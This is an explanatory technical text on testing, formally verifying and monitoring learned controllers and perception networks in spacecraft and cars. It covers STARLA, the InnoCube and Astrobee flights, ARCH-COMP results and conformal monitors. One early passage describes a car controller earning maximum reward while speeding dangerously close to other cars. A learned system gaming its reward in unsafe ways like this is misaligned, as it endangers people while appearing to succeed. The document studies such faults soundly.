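Clustering and retraining treat each wrong image separately. A learned controller gives a new command every second or so, and each command changes the situation it faces next, so a fault may show only after many steps. Suppose a weak magnetic disturbance makes one of a satellite's reaction wheels gain 1 rpm every second while the controller holds the satellite steady. The satellite points accurately for 25 minutes, until the wheel reaches its limit of 1,500 rpm and can no longer counter the disturbance. The satellite then drifts off target, a failure that a ten-minute test would not reveal.

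### A satellite turn as an episode

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for such a sequence, shown here for InnoCube turning to a new direction. The state is the situation at one moment, including how far the satellite points from its target, how fast it rotates and how fast its wheels spin. The action is the controller's command in that state, here three wheel torques. The policy is the rule that links states to actions, which for InnoCube's learned controller is the neural network. The reward is a number that the simulator returns after each action. An episode is one run from start to end, such as a 100-second turn.

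Djebko and colleagues based their reward on the error e = 1 − cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the satellite's attitude and its target. As long as the error kept shrinking, the network earned this much per second, before penalties:

reward = exp(−e / 0.14)

That gives 0.12 at 90° and 0.78 at 30°. Within about 1° of the target, the reward jumped to as much as 21. Turning away from the target, rotating fast and changing the torque commands abruptly all reduced the reward.

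A high average reward can hide rare disasters. If 998 of 1,000 simulated turns earn 1,500 points each and the satellite spins out of control in the other two, earning −200 each, the average is still 1,496.6.

An agent can also earn a high reward while behaving unsafely. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that gains a point for every step above 60 mph and loses one for every step below. The car earns the maximum reward even if it speeds past others with centimetres to spare, but a low reward if it drives at 25 mph. The paper defines a functional fault as an episode that reaches an unsafe state, and a reward fault as an episode that earns too little reward. Its method, STARLA, searches for functional faults.

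Even if a policy always chooses the same action in the same state, two runs from the same start can end differently because of chance factors such as gusts, other road users or slow-starting wheels.

### How STARLA finds faulty episodes

STARLA needs episodes from the controller's training and the values that the controller assigns to its possible actions. It works in five steps:

1. Collect episodes, some from running the finished controller from random starts and some saved from its training.
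2. Group similar states.
3. Train a classifier to predict from the groups an episode visits whether it is faulty.
4. Use a genetic search to recombine and alter episodes.
5. Run the resulting episodes to check which ones really fail.

For the grouping, STARLA uses Q-values. Q(s, a) is the controller's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s. Two states belong to the same group if, for every action a:

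⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and d sets how coarse the groups are. With d = 1 and two actions, a state with values of 12.3 and 10.8 falls into the same group as one with 12.9 and 10.1, because both round up to 13 and 11.

The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of d. In one task, the smallest d produced 195,073 groups, and the classifier was right 63% of the time, slightly less than the 65% or so it would have scored by always answering "not faulty". Accuracy rose to 97% with 1,035 groups and fell to 77% with only four. The 97% may be partly due to each episode including its final state, in which any fault has already happened.

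The genetic search favours episodes with a low reward, a high predicted chance of a fault, and a narrow margin between the controller's best and second-best actions. It recombines two episodes by finding a group of states that both visit and joining the start of one episode to the end of the other there. This takes no simulation time. It alters an episode by changing one state slightly and running the controller from there.

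A joined episode may be impossible, so the last step replays it. If the controller chooses a different action from the one in the episode, STARLA gives it the episode's stored state instead of the real one. If the action still differs, STARLA discards the episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend these swaps by noting that real sensors are noisy too. In one task, the cosine distance between the stored and real states was below 0.25 in 94% of swaps. This allows an angle of up to 41° between the two state vectors, so some swaps may go beyond sensor noise.

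### Results on two small tasks

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested STARLA on two standard control problems. In Cart-Pole, the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They counted a fault when the cart moved more than 2.4 units from the centre of its track, but not when the pole fell. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and they counted a fault when it crossed the left border.

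Random testing had the same number of runs. The starting episodes counted towards that number in one comparison but not in the other, as might be the case if a supplier provided them.

| Task | Starting episodes | Runs allowed | Faulty episodes, random | Faulty episodes, STARLA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | free | 5,441 | 1,789 | 2,367 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole | counted | 6,941 | 2,291 | 2,861 | 25% |
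| Mountain Car | free | 2,948 | 390 | 466 | 19% |
| Mountain Car | counted | 4,448 | 591 | 657 | 11% |

All four differences were statistically significant, but failures were easy to find in these controllers. The Cart-Pole controller failed in a third of random runs, partly because its reward included no penalty for leaving the track. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect far fewer faults in real systems, which would leave the classifier few failures to learn from. If a controller fails once in 10,000 episodes, there is an 86% chance that 1,500 random episodes will contain no failure.

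The table also counts faulty episodes rather than their causes, and recombined episodes are likely to repeat the same few failures. The researchers acknowledge that random testing may find more faults in the same time when simulation is fast.

They also used decision trees to turn the faulty episodes into rules. One Cart-Pole rule describes a cart close to the right border with its pole leaning far to the right. By then the controller has to push right to save the pole, which sends the cart over the border. An engineer could retrain the controller to avoid getting into such positions. The Cart-Pole rules had a median precision of almost 99%, but all the faulty examples came from the search and all the harmless ones from random runs, so the trees may have partly learned to tell the two sources apart.

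The researchers did not test any driving controllers. One of them works at General Motors, but the car on the motorway is only an illustration. MORLOT uses reinforcement learning in driving tests, but to train the tester rather than the controller being tested.

### Testing controllers that rarely fail

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a way to test a trained controller that needs no examples of failure. A search algorithm first solves the task itself, in this case levels of the video game Super Mario Bros. Wherever the algorithm reaches a dead end and has to backtrack, a wrong move can be fatal, so testers put the trained controller into those situations.

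*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) argues that reward is a poor guide for testing a well-trained controller, because it stays high in nearly every situation. Its method instead uses people's prior knowledge of which versions of a task are hard. For a satellite, those might be long turns that begin with a fast spin. The paper reports that the method reduced testing effort by more than half compared with random testing.

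Another 2026 method, *DreamTest*, trains a surrogate model to predict how an episode will unfold, and uses the predictions to choose starting conditions worth running. The paper also identifies two flaws in how researchers have evaluated such methods. Failures recorded during training may no longer happen with the finished controller, and a search that starts from known failures may find the same ones again. *DreamTest* therefore reruns each case on the finished controller and counts only new failures. It found more of these on average than the alternatives did on each of its three benchmarks.

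STARLA avoids part of the problem by rerunning its final episodes. But 611 of the 2,111 episodes used to train its Cart-Pole classifier came from the controller's training, and its search starts from a population that includes known failures.

### InnoCube's controller in orbit

The most direct evidence about a learned controller comes from the InnoCube satellite. The last stage of training its network in simulation took a billion steps, or about 32 years at one decision per second. Djebko and colleagues varied the satellite's inertia and starting rotation, and added sensor noise measured in a vacuum chamber.

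The real satellite still behaved differently from the simulated one:

- After the wheels switched on, each one ignored commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds.
- At low speeds a wheel sometimes failed to respond for several seconds.
- The measured wheel speed could jump by more than 150 rpm although the wheel had not changed speed.
- The satellite was more magnetic than expected, and operators could use only one of the two sets of coils meant to compensate for this.

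Djebko and colleagues chose not to add these effects to the simulator and retrain the network, because they wanted to see whether it could handle them without having been trained on them.

The operators limited what a bad network could do. They capped each session at 15 minutes and wheel speed at 1,500 rpm on two axes and 700 rpm on the third. The Safety Cage would switch the controller off if the satellite rotated faster than 20° per second about any axis. InnoCube could then tumble safely, because it has solar panels on all its long sides.

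The wheel limits alone would not have guaranteed the rotation limit. If the satellite starts at rest and one wheel speeds up, the body turns the other way at:

body rate = wheel inertia × wheel speed / satellite inertia

With the inertias in the simulation model, 1,500 rpm turns the satellite at about 12° per second. On the third axis, about which it turns most easily, 700 rpm produces about 24° per second, so the separate check on rotation was necessary. Because the Safety Cage never had to intervene, these flights did not test it.

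The first manoeuvre took place on 30 October 2025, with an earlier version of the network. The satellite settled within 1° of its target on every axis after 114 seconds. In December, the final version flew two planned sets of turns, one that mostly repeated a 120° turn and one with varied turns. The conventional controller flew the same sets. In the table, a turn counts as settled if the error on every axis stayed below 1° for at least 15 seconds.

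| Set | Controller | Turns settled | Largest average error on any axis | Largest single error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | learned | 7 of 7 | 0.13° | 0.91° |
| Repeated | conventional | 3 of 7 | 1.62° | 2.58° |
| Varied | learned | 6 of 6 | 0.21° | 0.88° |
| Varied | conventional | 2 of 6 | 2.60° | 5.62° |

The errors are those that remained after each turn had settled. Djebko and colleagues had to relax the limit to 1.8° and 2.0° for the conventional controller before all its turns counted as settled.

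### Why the conventional controller did worse

If both controllers were equally likely to settle, a gap as large as 13 of 13 against 5 of 13 would occur only about 0.2% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. But the gap does not show that learned control is better in general. InnoCube's mission never needed accuracy better than 17°, so nobody had tuned the conventional controller for precision. Djebko and colleagues present it as a reference for the satellite's normal behaviour.

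Its large errors were nearly all in roll, the axis on which engineers had cut the gains to a fifth. The published numbers suggest an explanation. Once the satellite has almost stopped rotating, the controller's roll command is about:

torque = 0.0008 × sin(error / 2)

The simulation model gives the wheels a minimum torque of 0.000015 N·m. If smaller commands have no effect, the roll error must exceed about 2.2° before the wheel reacts. In one manoeuvre, the roll error stayed just below this threshold, between 1.8° and 2.1°, for 80 seconds. On the other two axes, where the gain is five times higher, the threshold would be 0.4°. A higher roll gain might therefore have closed much of the gap.

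The learned controller was no faster either, and its torque commands were more aggressive. The same 120° turn took 36 to 38 seconds in simulation but 44 to 96 seconds in orbit. The simulator predicted the final accuracy well but underestimated how long the turn would take and how much that time would vary.

Only the gyroscope measured these errors, so a leftover bias of 0.02° per second in its readings would turn the satellite 1.2° off target in a minute without showing up in the figures.

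### A correction added to a conventional controller

HOPAS, an earlier project on ESA's OPS-SAT satellite, was more cautious. Its network added a correction to the conventional controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. If engineers limit the size of the correction, they also limit the harm a bad network can do. According to Djebko and colleagues, the project aimed for a demonstration in orbit, but its full closed loop ran only in simulation and in ground tests.

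### Astrobee on the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped NASA robot, about 30 cm across, that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) replaced its conventional motion control with a network trained by reinforcement learning. The network receives the robot's speeds and its distance from a target position and orientation, and outputs three forces and three torques.

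The network was trained on 22 levels of increasing difficulty, starting with a fixed target half a metre away and gradually varying the target and the robot's mass. In simulation, it ended within 10 cm and 20° of 92% of its targets. A network trained without the levels did so for about 10%.

The team then tested the robot on a granite table, where it floated on air bearings and could move only in a plane. It undocked successfully with and without a robotic arm attached. On the station, the network controlled undocking, rotation, straight-line movement and redocking. The undocking move stopped short of its half-metre target but stayed within tolerance.

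A short demonstration is a weak check on a network with a known failure rate. If each of four manoeuvres has an 8% chance of failing, all four will succeed about 72% of the time. Stewart and colleagues believe their other simulation results would also have been reproduced on the station if there had been time to test them, but four successful types of manoeuvre with one network are weak evidence for that.

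### Tracking the Moon with a network trained on board

*Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small satellite that trained a network in space and then used it to point at the Moon. The network marks the Moon's pixels in a thermal image but does not choose the commands. Ordinary software filters the Moon's position and sends the attitude control system the direction to turn. The on-board computer trained the network on 40 images in about 13 minutes, using labels sent from the ground rather than reinforcement learning. The network's average intersection over union (IoU) was above 0.9.

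That accuracy did not make the tracking work. The code crashed on the first of seven attempts, and the filter diverged on the second. The table shows the other five, which all used the same trained network. The error is the distance between the point the satellite aimed for and the centre of the image, averaged over the first three minutes.

| Date in 2026 | Gain | Images per second | Average error |
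|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 2 | 1 | 200 pixels |
| 9 January | 2 | 1 | 580 pixels |
| 10 January | 1 | 2 | 177 pixels |
| 26 January | 0.5 | 2 | 7 pixels |
| 30 January | 0.5 | 2 | 14 pixels |

The gain is how far the satellite turns for each pixel of error, and the team had set it to 2 by mistake. The software had also used a queue of four images, so it reacted to old ones. The team shortened the queue to one image from 9 January.

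A simplified calculation shows why delay and gain must be considered together. Suppose the satellite turns instantly but always reacts to the previous image, and the Moon starts 10 pixels off centre. With a gain of 1, the error goes 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. With a gain of 0.5, it goes 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 and shrinks towards zero. Lowering the gain would not have changed the network's score in an offline test.

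In a ground test, the computer had lost power about 30 seconds into training, another problem that an accuracy score could not show. The team had earlier tested the power supply with a heavier average load, but training caused brief spikes in current that the satellite could not deliver. They solved this by running the computer in a lower power mode.

### What thirteen successful turns establish

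The InnoCube flights show that a network trained only in simulation can point a real satellite, and that it can tolerate some faults it never met in training. They say much less about how often it would fail. If n independent tests all succeed, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 13 turns succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 21%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of turns fail, a team would need 299 successes in a row, or 43 sessions of seven turns. To show that fewer than 0.1% fail, it would need 2,995 successes in a row.

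Even these numbers hold only if the tests are a random sample of the conditions the controller will face. InnoCube's turns took place on two days, minutes apart, with the same wheels, and half of them were the same turn. None was made with a failed wheel. In *Intelligent Control of Spacecraft Reaction Wheel Attitude Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, El-Dalahmeh, Jabbarpour and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for that case and report that it pointed more accurately than a conventional one, but only in simulation.

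The 15-minute sessions were also too short to reveal a slow build-up of wheel speed like the one in the opening example. InnoCube's original network had a second part that used magnetic coils to slow the wheels, but testing that part fully takes more than 2,000 seconds, and the December flights did not include it.

Most of the evidence about rare failures will therefore have to come from simulation, but data from the flights can improve that evidence. Engineers could add the delayed and unresponsive wheels to the simulator, check that it then reproduces the 44 to 96 seconds seen in orbit, and use it to search for combinations of delays and starting spins that make the controller lose its target.

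## Mathematical proofs and monitoring during operation

InnoCube's 13 successful turns covered 13 starting conditions, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every starting condition in a range. Current tools can produce such proofs only for small networks with precisely stated requirements. In other cases, engineers can add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the learned component during operation and triggers a safe response when the learned component appears unreliable.

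### What a proof about a network establishes

A trained network is a fixed function, so a statement such as "for every input in this range, the output is at most 0.3" is either true or false. A verification program tries to determine which, and returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that violates the statement), or no answer if it runs out of time or precision.

For classifiers, the usual statement is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input close to x:

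|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i ⇒ class(x′) = class(x)

For an image, x′ᵢ and xᵢ are the new and old values of one pixel, and ε is the largest change allowed. The proof covers every combination of allowed changes, which no number of tests could do. It does not show that the original answer was right, because a network can misclassify a pedestrian as a lamp post and give the same wrong answer after every allowed change. It also covers only changes to one image, so the next image needs its own proof.

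### Interval bounds

The simplest way to look for a proof is to push ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take a tiny network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − h2

Suppose x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, x2 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 0.3.

1. The smallest possible x1 − x2 is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so h1 lies in [0.3, 0.7].
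2. The smallest possible x1 + x2 − 1 is 0.3 and the largest is 0.7, so h2 also lies in [0.3, 0.7].
3. The smallest y is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and the largest is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The attempt fails because 0.4 is more than 0.3, but the statement is true. Both neurons are always positive here, so y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = 1 − 2·x2, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The interval method overestimated the maximum because it treated h1 and h2 as unrelated. For y to reach 0.4, x1 would have to be 1.1 in one neuron and 0.9 in the other.

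One remedy is to split the inputs. If the engineer handles x1 from 0.9 to 1.0 and from 1.0 to 1.1 separately, h1 and h2 lie in [0.3, 0.6] in one half and [0.4, 0.7] in the other. In both halves y is at most 0.3, which completes the proof. But halving every input of a network with 12 inputs produces 4,096 boxes, and for a 1000 × 600 colour picture, halving every value produces so many boxes that their number has more than 540,000 digits. Better tools also track how each neuron depends on the inputs, which in this example gives 1 − 2·x2 directly.

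A program can also compute an exact answer by checking separately the cases where each neuron's output is zero and where it is positive. Ten neurons give at most 1,024 combinations of cases, and 100 neurons give at most about 10³⁰. Programs can rule out most combinations early, but no known method keeps the work from growing exponentially in the worst case.

### Proving part of a fault detector

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) applies exact verification to software that checks for early signs of failure in satellite reaction wheels. The software estimates a wheel's friction from its spin rate and torque, builds two histograms of how the friction changes, and passes each histogram to its own network of 10 neurons. Each network checks for one type of anomaly and rates its urgency from 1 to 3.

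The researchers wanted to prove that a little noise in the measurements would not change the result. Their verification program, Marabou, could analyse the networks, but they knew of no tool that could analyse the Python code that computes the histograms. They therefore added noise to each recording 10 times, computed the 10 histograms, and had Marabou check every histogram in which each bin's value lay between the lowest and highest values for that bin in the 10. The proof covers this range of histograms, but real noise may produce a histogram outside it, and the range also includes histograms that no noise could produce.

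For one recording, with noise at 0.5% of the signal's amplitude, Marabou found a histogram in the envelope that changed the urgency from 1 to 2. Scaling recordings by more than 2% also often changed the result, though usually the urgency rather than whether the network detected an anomaly. Strong random noise was more serious because it could make the networks miss anomalies.

For one anomaly, Longuet and colleagues also proved that every histogram within certain limits receives urgency 1. About 11% of the recorded histograms with that urgency lie outside the limits, and the researchers found no such limits for urgency 2 or for the other anomaly. On-board software could in principle check whether each new histogram falls within proven limits and treat those that don't with more caution.

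### Following a closed loop

A controller's output changes its next input, so a proof about a single decision is not enough. Verification programs compute reachable sets, which contain every state the system could be in at each moment:

1. Take the set of all possible starting states.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give in these states.
3. Bound the states to which the physics can then lead, including those between two decisions.
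4. Check whether this set touches a forbidden state. If not, repeat from the new set.

If none of the computed sets contains a forbidden state, no run of the model from those starting states can reach one. But any looseness in the bounds carries into the next step. Suppose a satellite's pointing error lies between 0.9 and 1.1 degrees, and a network has learned to correct half of the error at each step. After one step, the true error lies between 0.45 and 0.55 degrees. Plain interval arithmetic, however, treats the error and the correction as unrelated, so it computes a range from 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35 to 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65 degrees. This range is 0.3 degrees wide, up from 0.2, although the true range has narrowed to 0.1. After 10 steps, the true range is 0.0002 degrees wide and the computed one is more than 11 degrees wide.

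### Results on vehicle and spacecraft controllers

Developers of these programs compare them every year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition with shared problems and hardware. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results of four programs on 12 problems with neural network controllers. Four of the problems concern vehicles or spacecraft like those discussed here:

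| Controller | Hidden layers × neurons | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead slows | Proved by all four programs in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Attitude control | 3 × 64 | Avoid a forbidden set of states for 3 s | Proved by three programs in 3 to 7 s |
| Quadrotor (small drone) | 3 × 64 | Reach a given height and stay there, within 5 s | Proved by two programs, in 33 s and 58 min |
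| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | Stay below a speed limit for 40 s | Not proved by any program |

The fourth program's result for attitude control is unclear because the competition report's table lists the requirement as violated, but the text lists it as proved.

The proofs were quick to compute, but they cover a narrow set of conditions. In the attitude problem, each of the six starting values can vary by only 0.01. Covering a range ten times as wide in all six would take a million such proofs, or about 37 days at the fastest program's speed. The proof also covers only three seconds of motion, and InnoCube's turns took much longer.

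In the docking problem, the spacecraft has to keep its speed below a limit that shrinks as it approaches its target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. Simulations suggest that the controller obeys the limit, but the reachable set computed by one program grew until it was useless. Sasaki and colleagues blame the curved shape of the requirement. The starting conditions probably make it harder. At the nearest starting point, 99 m away, the limit is 0.403 m/s, and the fastest allowed start is already at 0.396 m/s. Bounds that are only 2% too loose would therefore spoil the proof. One program did succeed when its developers halved the range of starting speeds in each direction.

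Developers can also train a controller to be easier to verify. One verification problem includes two versions of a network that steers a robot around an obstacle. Developers trained the first in the ordinary way and the second on whole sets of states, so that small differences would matter less. One program took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Another program could verify only the second.

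A proof also depends on the model of the physics and the timing. In a pendulum problem, three programs proved that a controller updating its command every 0.05 seconds met the requirement. The fourth program assumed continuous updates and found a violation. Similarly, a proof that assumes a satellite's wheels respond immediately would not cover InnoCube, whose wheels ignored commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on.

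No network in the competition has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, whereas InnoCube's controller has 39 inputs. The list of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although one program became several times faster on some of those problems.

### Why camera perception lacks a property to prove

Proofs are feasible for small controllers because these controllers have few inputs and engineers can state what they must achieve. The cruise controller receives a few numbers, such as its speed and the distance to the car ahead, and its requirement is a formula in the same quantities. A pedestrian detector receives about 1.8 million numbers, and there is no such formula for what it must detect.

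Local robustness is the usual substitute, but it covers the wrong kind of change for most driving. A proof for changes of 1% in every pixel does not cover the same pedestrian one step further to the left, because that step changes some pixels by much more than 1%. Including the camera in the proof is harder still, because the program would need to bound every image that the camera could record from a set of positions, in any light and weather. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) cites the difficulty of modelling the physical environment as a main reason why formal methods have worked better for decisions and control than for perception.

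Engineers can prove properties of the rest of the car if they assume something about perception. For example, they might assume that the reported distance is always within 2 m of the true distance, add 2 m of uncertainty to the controller's input, and prove that the car still stops in time. Only tests can support the assumption, so it makes sense to keep checking it while the car is driving.

### Watching a perception system in operation

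*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) says that a monitor should be simple enough for engineers to rely on. That is difficult for perception. In the paper's example of an emergency braking system, a laser can detect that something is ahead, but not whether it is a pedestrian or a moving vehicle. A monitor that stopped the car for every object would make the car useless in traffic.

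Many monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues object that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. They would judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it detects. Engineers who know the system's hazard boundary could count only the errors that the rest of the car cannot tolerate.

Antonante and colleagues detect faults by comparing the outputs of several components. If radar and lidar both detect an obstacle and the camera does not, one of their methods looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the disagreement, which here is a fault in the camera. They tested their methods on Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. The checks usually took less than five milliseconds, and in realistic scenarios the alarm came early enough to stop the car before an accident. But the smallest explanation can be wrong. If fog prevents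 both the camera and the lidar from detecting an obstacle, the method may identify the radar as faulty.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. Engineers train it on normal data, so it should reproduce normal data well and unusual data badly. A monitor raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. If four readings are 10, 10, 18 and 10 and the network returns 10 each time, the mean squared error is 64 / 4 = 16.

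In *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on telemetry from the four reaction wheels of an ESA Earth observation satellite. They set the alarm threshold so that fewer than 0.1% of normal samples would exceed it. The probability that a faulty sample had a higher anomaly score than a normal one was 1 or close to it. But the researchers created the faults by adding noise, offsets and spikes as strong as the signal, and a bearing that wears out slowly would be much harder to detect.

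Results on ESA's dataset of spacecraft anomalies are more modest. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, tested another kind of detector on two missions in chronological order, so that it could learn only from the past. It reached an F0.5 score of about 0.70 on both. This score combines precision P, the share of alarms that are real, with recall R, the share of anomalies found, and gives more weight to precision:

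F0.5 = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

A detector with 80% precision would score 0.70 if it found 47% of the anomalies. The two studies used different detectors and measures, so the gap between their scores does not show which detector is better. It is still a reason to distrust near-perfect scores on artificial faults.

### Ensemble uncertainty

Another kind of monitor runs several networks trained separately for the same task and raises an alarm when their outputs disagree. If five networks estimate the distance to a pedestrian as 20, 21, 20, 19 and 20 m, the standard deviation is 0.6 m. If the estimates are 20, 34, 12, 25 and 19 m, it is 7.3 m, and the car should not rely on the average.

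Running an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one, and an ensemble misses any mistake that all its networks share. In *Hera AI FDIR*, a set of slides on telemetry monitoring for ESA's Hera spacecraft, Malek (2025) rejects ensembles as too demanding for the on-board computer and adds that deciding which network to trust is complicated. Hera also could not use ORBIT's less demanding method, which reruns one network with different neurons switched off, because the software on its computer did not support it.

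### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a figure for how often the monitor will be wrong, which thresholds on error or disagreement do not. It does this by returning a set of possible answers. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses it to monitor a network that recognises traffic signs.

The engineer first sets aside some labelled images for calibration and gives each a score for how unusual it is. One such score is a ratio like surprise adequacy, except that it measures both distances from the image being scored. For a new image, the monitor tries out every label in turn and computes a p-value, the share of calibration images that are at least as unusual. With 1,000 calibration images, the results might be:

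| Label tried | Calibration images at least as unusual | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 300 | 0.30 |
| No entry | 80 | 0.08 |
| Give way | 4 | 0.004 |

The set contains every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen error rate ε. With ε = 0.05, it contains "stop" and "no entry", so the monitor raises an alarm. With ε = 0.1, only "stop" remains, and the car can use that label. A lower error rate therefore produces larger sets and more alarms. An empty set suggests that the sign resembles nothing in the training data.

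The guarantee is that the set leaves out the correct label with a probability of at most ε, apart from a small correction that depends on the number of calibration images. It holds for any network and any scoring method, but only if the calibration images and the new ones are independent samples from the same distribution. Consecutive images from one drive are not independent, and images from an unfamiliar country come from a different distribution. The guarantee can therefore fail in the conditions where engineers want a monitor.

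*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, points out that the error rate is also an average. If 80% of images show daylight, an overall error rate of 5% could consist of 1% by day and 21% at night. The overall rate also does not apply separately to the images that the car accepts. If only half of the images produce a single label and all the errors fall among them, the car is wrong on 10% of the signs it acts on.

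Space engineers have applied conformal prediction to telemetry. Malek's slides list a conformal check among the features implemented for Hera, and *Satellite reaction wheels fault detection based on normalized conformal prediction intervals* (2026) applies one to friction in reaction wheels. ESA is also funding a project with the Polish company KP Labs and Airbus to develop verification methods for telemetry monitoring, vision-based navigation and Earth observation. According to ESA, the project team presented work in Cracow in April 2026 on combining formal verification with conformal prediction for spacecraft telemetry. The two methods complement each other because a proof can cover every small disturbance around a known piece of telemetry, while conformal prediction limits the average error on new telemetry that resembles the old.

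### Predicting a controller's failure

A monitor for a learned controller has to warn before the system reaches an unsafe state. In Cart-Pole, for example, a useful alarm would come while the cart can still turn back. SMARLA provides such warnings for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Like STARLA, it groups states by the controller's Q-values. During each episode, a classifier trained on earlier episodes then estimates how likely the current one is to end in a safety violation.

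Like STARLA's classifier, this one has little to learn from if the controller rarely fails. Its estimates also have no guarantee by themselves. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) addresses the lack of a guarantee by combining conformal prediction with a model that predicts an aircraft's future states.

### The cost of false alarms

A car that processes 10 images a second processes 36,000 an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them would raise 360 false alarms an hour, or one every 10 seconds. Suppose the detector makes a dangerous error in one image out of 10,000 and the monitor catches 95% of these errors. That adds 3.4 justified alarms an hour, so about 99% of all alarms would be false, and a driver would soon ignore them.

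Engineers can require three flagged images in a row before the system responds. If the false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to about one every 28 hours. But false alarms, like missed detections, tend to come in runs, so the real reduction would be smaller. Waiting for two more images also delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 7 m.

### The VAIPOSA safety cage

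InnoCube's Safety Cage could only switch the learned controller off, but a cage can also adjust how much a system relies on each of two components. ESA's *Final Presentation available for NAVISP EL1-087 bis* (2026) describes VAIPOSA, a navigation project by the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler and the company GMV UK. It combines an engine that computes positions from navigation satellites such as GPS with a learned visual odometry engine, which estimates movement from successive camera images. The cage checks both engines for faults, assesses how reliable they are, and adjusts how much each contributes to the final estimate.

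VAIPOSA uses cut-off rules as well as weights. It probably needs both because weights alone can favour a faulty sensor. A common method weights each estimate by one over its squared error. If the satellite engine reports 100 m with a typical error of 3 m and the camera engine reports 104 m with an error of 1 m, the weights are 1/9 and 1, and the result is 103.6 m. If the camera freezes and keeps sending the same image, the camera engine may report that the vehicle is standing still, with a very small estimated error, and the weights would favour this wrong estimate. A rule that rejects identical images removes it. Identical images indicate a fault because even a stationary camera produces slightly different noise in each image.

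The project ran tests with frozen images, poor light, camera failures and weak satellite signals. ESA reports that combining the engines made navigation more accurate and more robust, especially when something had failed, but its announcement gives no figures. The arrangement depends on at least one engine working, and both may fail together in a dark tunnel.

### Choosing a safe response

An alarm helps only if the system has something safer to do. A car travelling at 130 km/h needs 82 m and 4.5 seconds to stop with hard braking (8 m/s²), or 217 m and 12 seconds with gentle braking (3 m/s²). The car still has to stay in its lane during that time, although the monitor has just flagged its perception as unreliable. Hard braking can also cause a crash. A driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the car, even with equally good brakes.

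The car therefore needs a backup that can steer for several seconds, perhaps using radar and the last reliable view of the lane, while the car slows down or hands control to the driver. The best response also depends on the fault. As Ferreira and colleagues explain, a backup sensor may help when the camera fails, but a network with no class for dogs cannot identify a dog however many images it processes. In that case the car should slow down without waiting for a better classification.

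A satellite far from anything else can often switch off a faulty controller and wait for instructions, as InnoCube could by tumbling safely. Near another object, doing nothing may cause a collision. The speed limit in the docking problem is 0.22 m/s at a distance of 10 m, and a spacecraft that switches off its thrusters while approaching at that speed will reach the target in about 45 seconds. It has to brake or move away, but choosing the direction requires knowing where the target is, which the faulty camera was supposed to measure. Engineers can prepare an escape manoeuvre based on the last position the monitor accepted, and plan the approach so that a spacecraft without thrust drifts past the target.

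## What safety standards and safety cases require

Before a car or satellite with a learned component goes into use, someone has to decide whether the tests, proofs and monitors are enough. Standards set out what developers must do and document. A safety case is the developers' argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Rules for cars

ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018, covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics and software. Developers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver could prevent that harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for level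 D, or one failure per 100 million hours.

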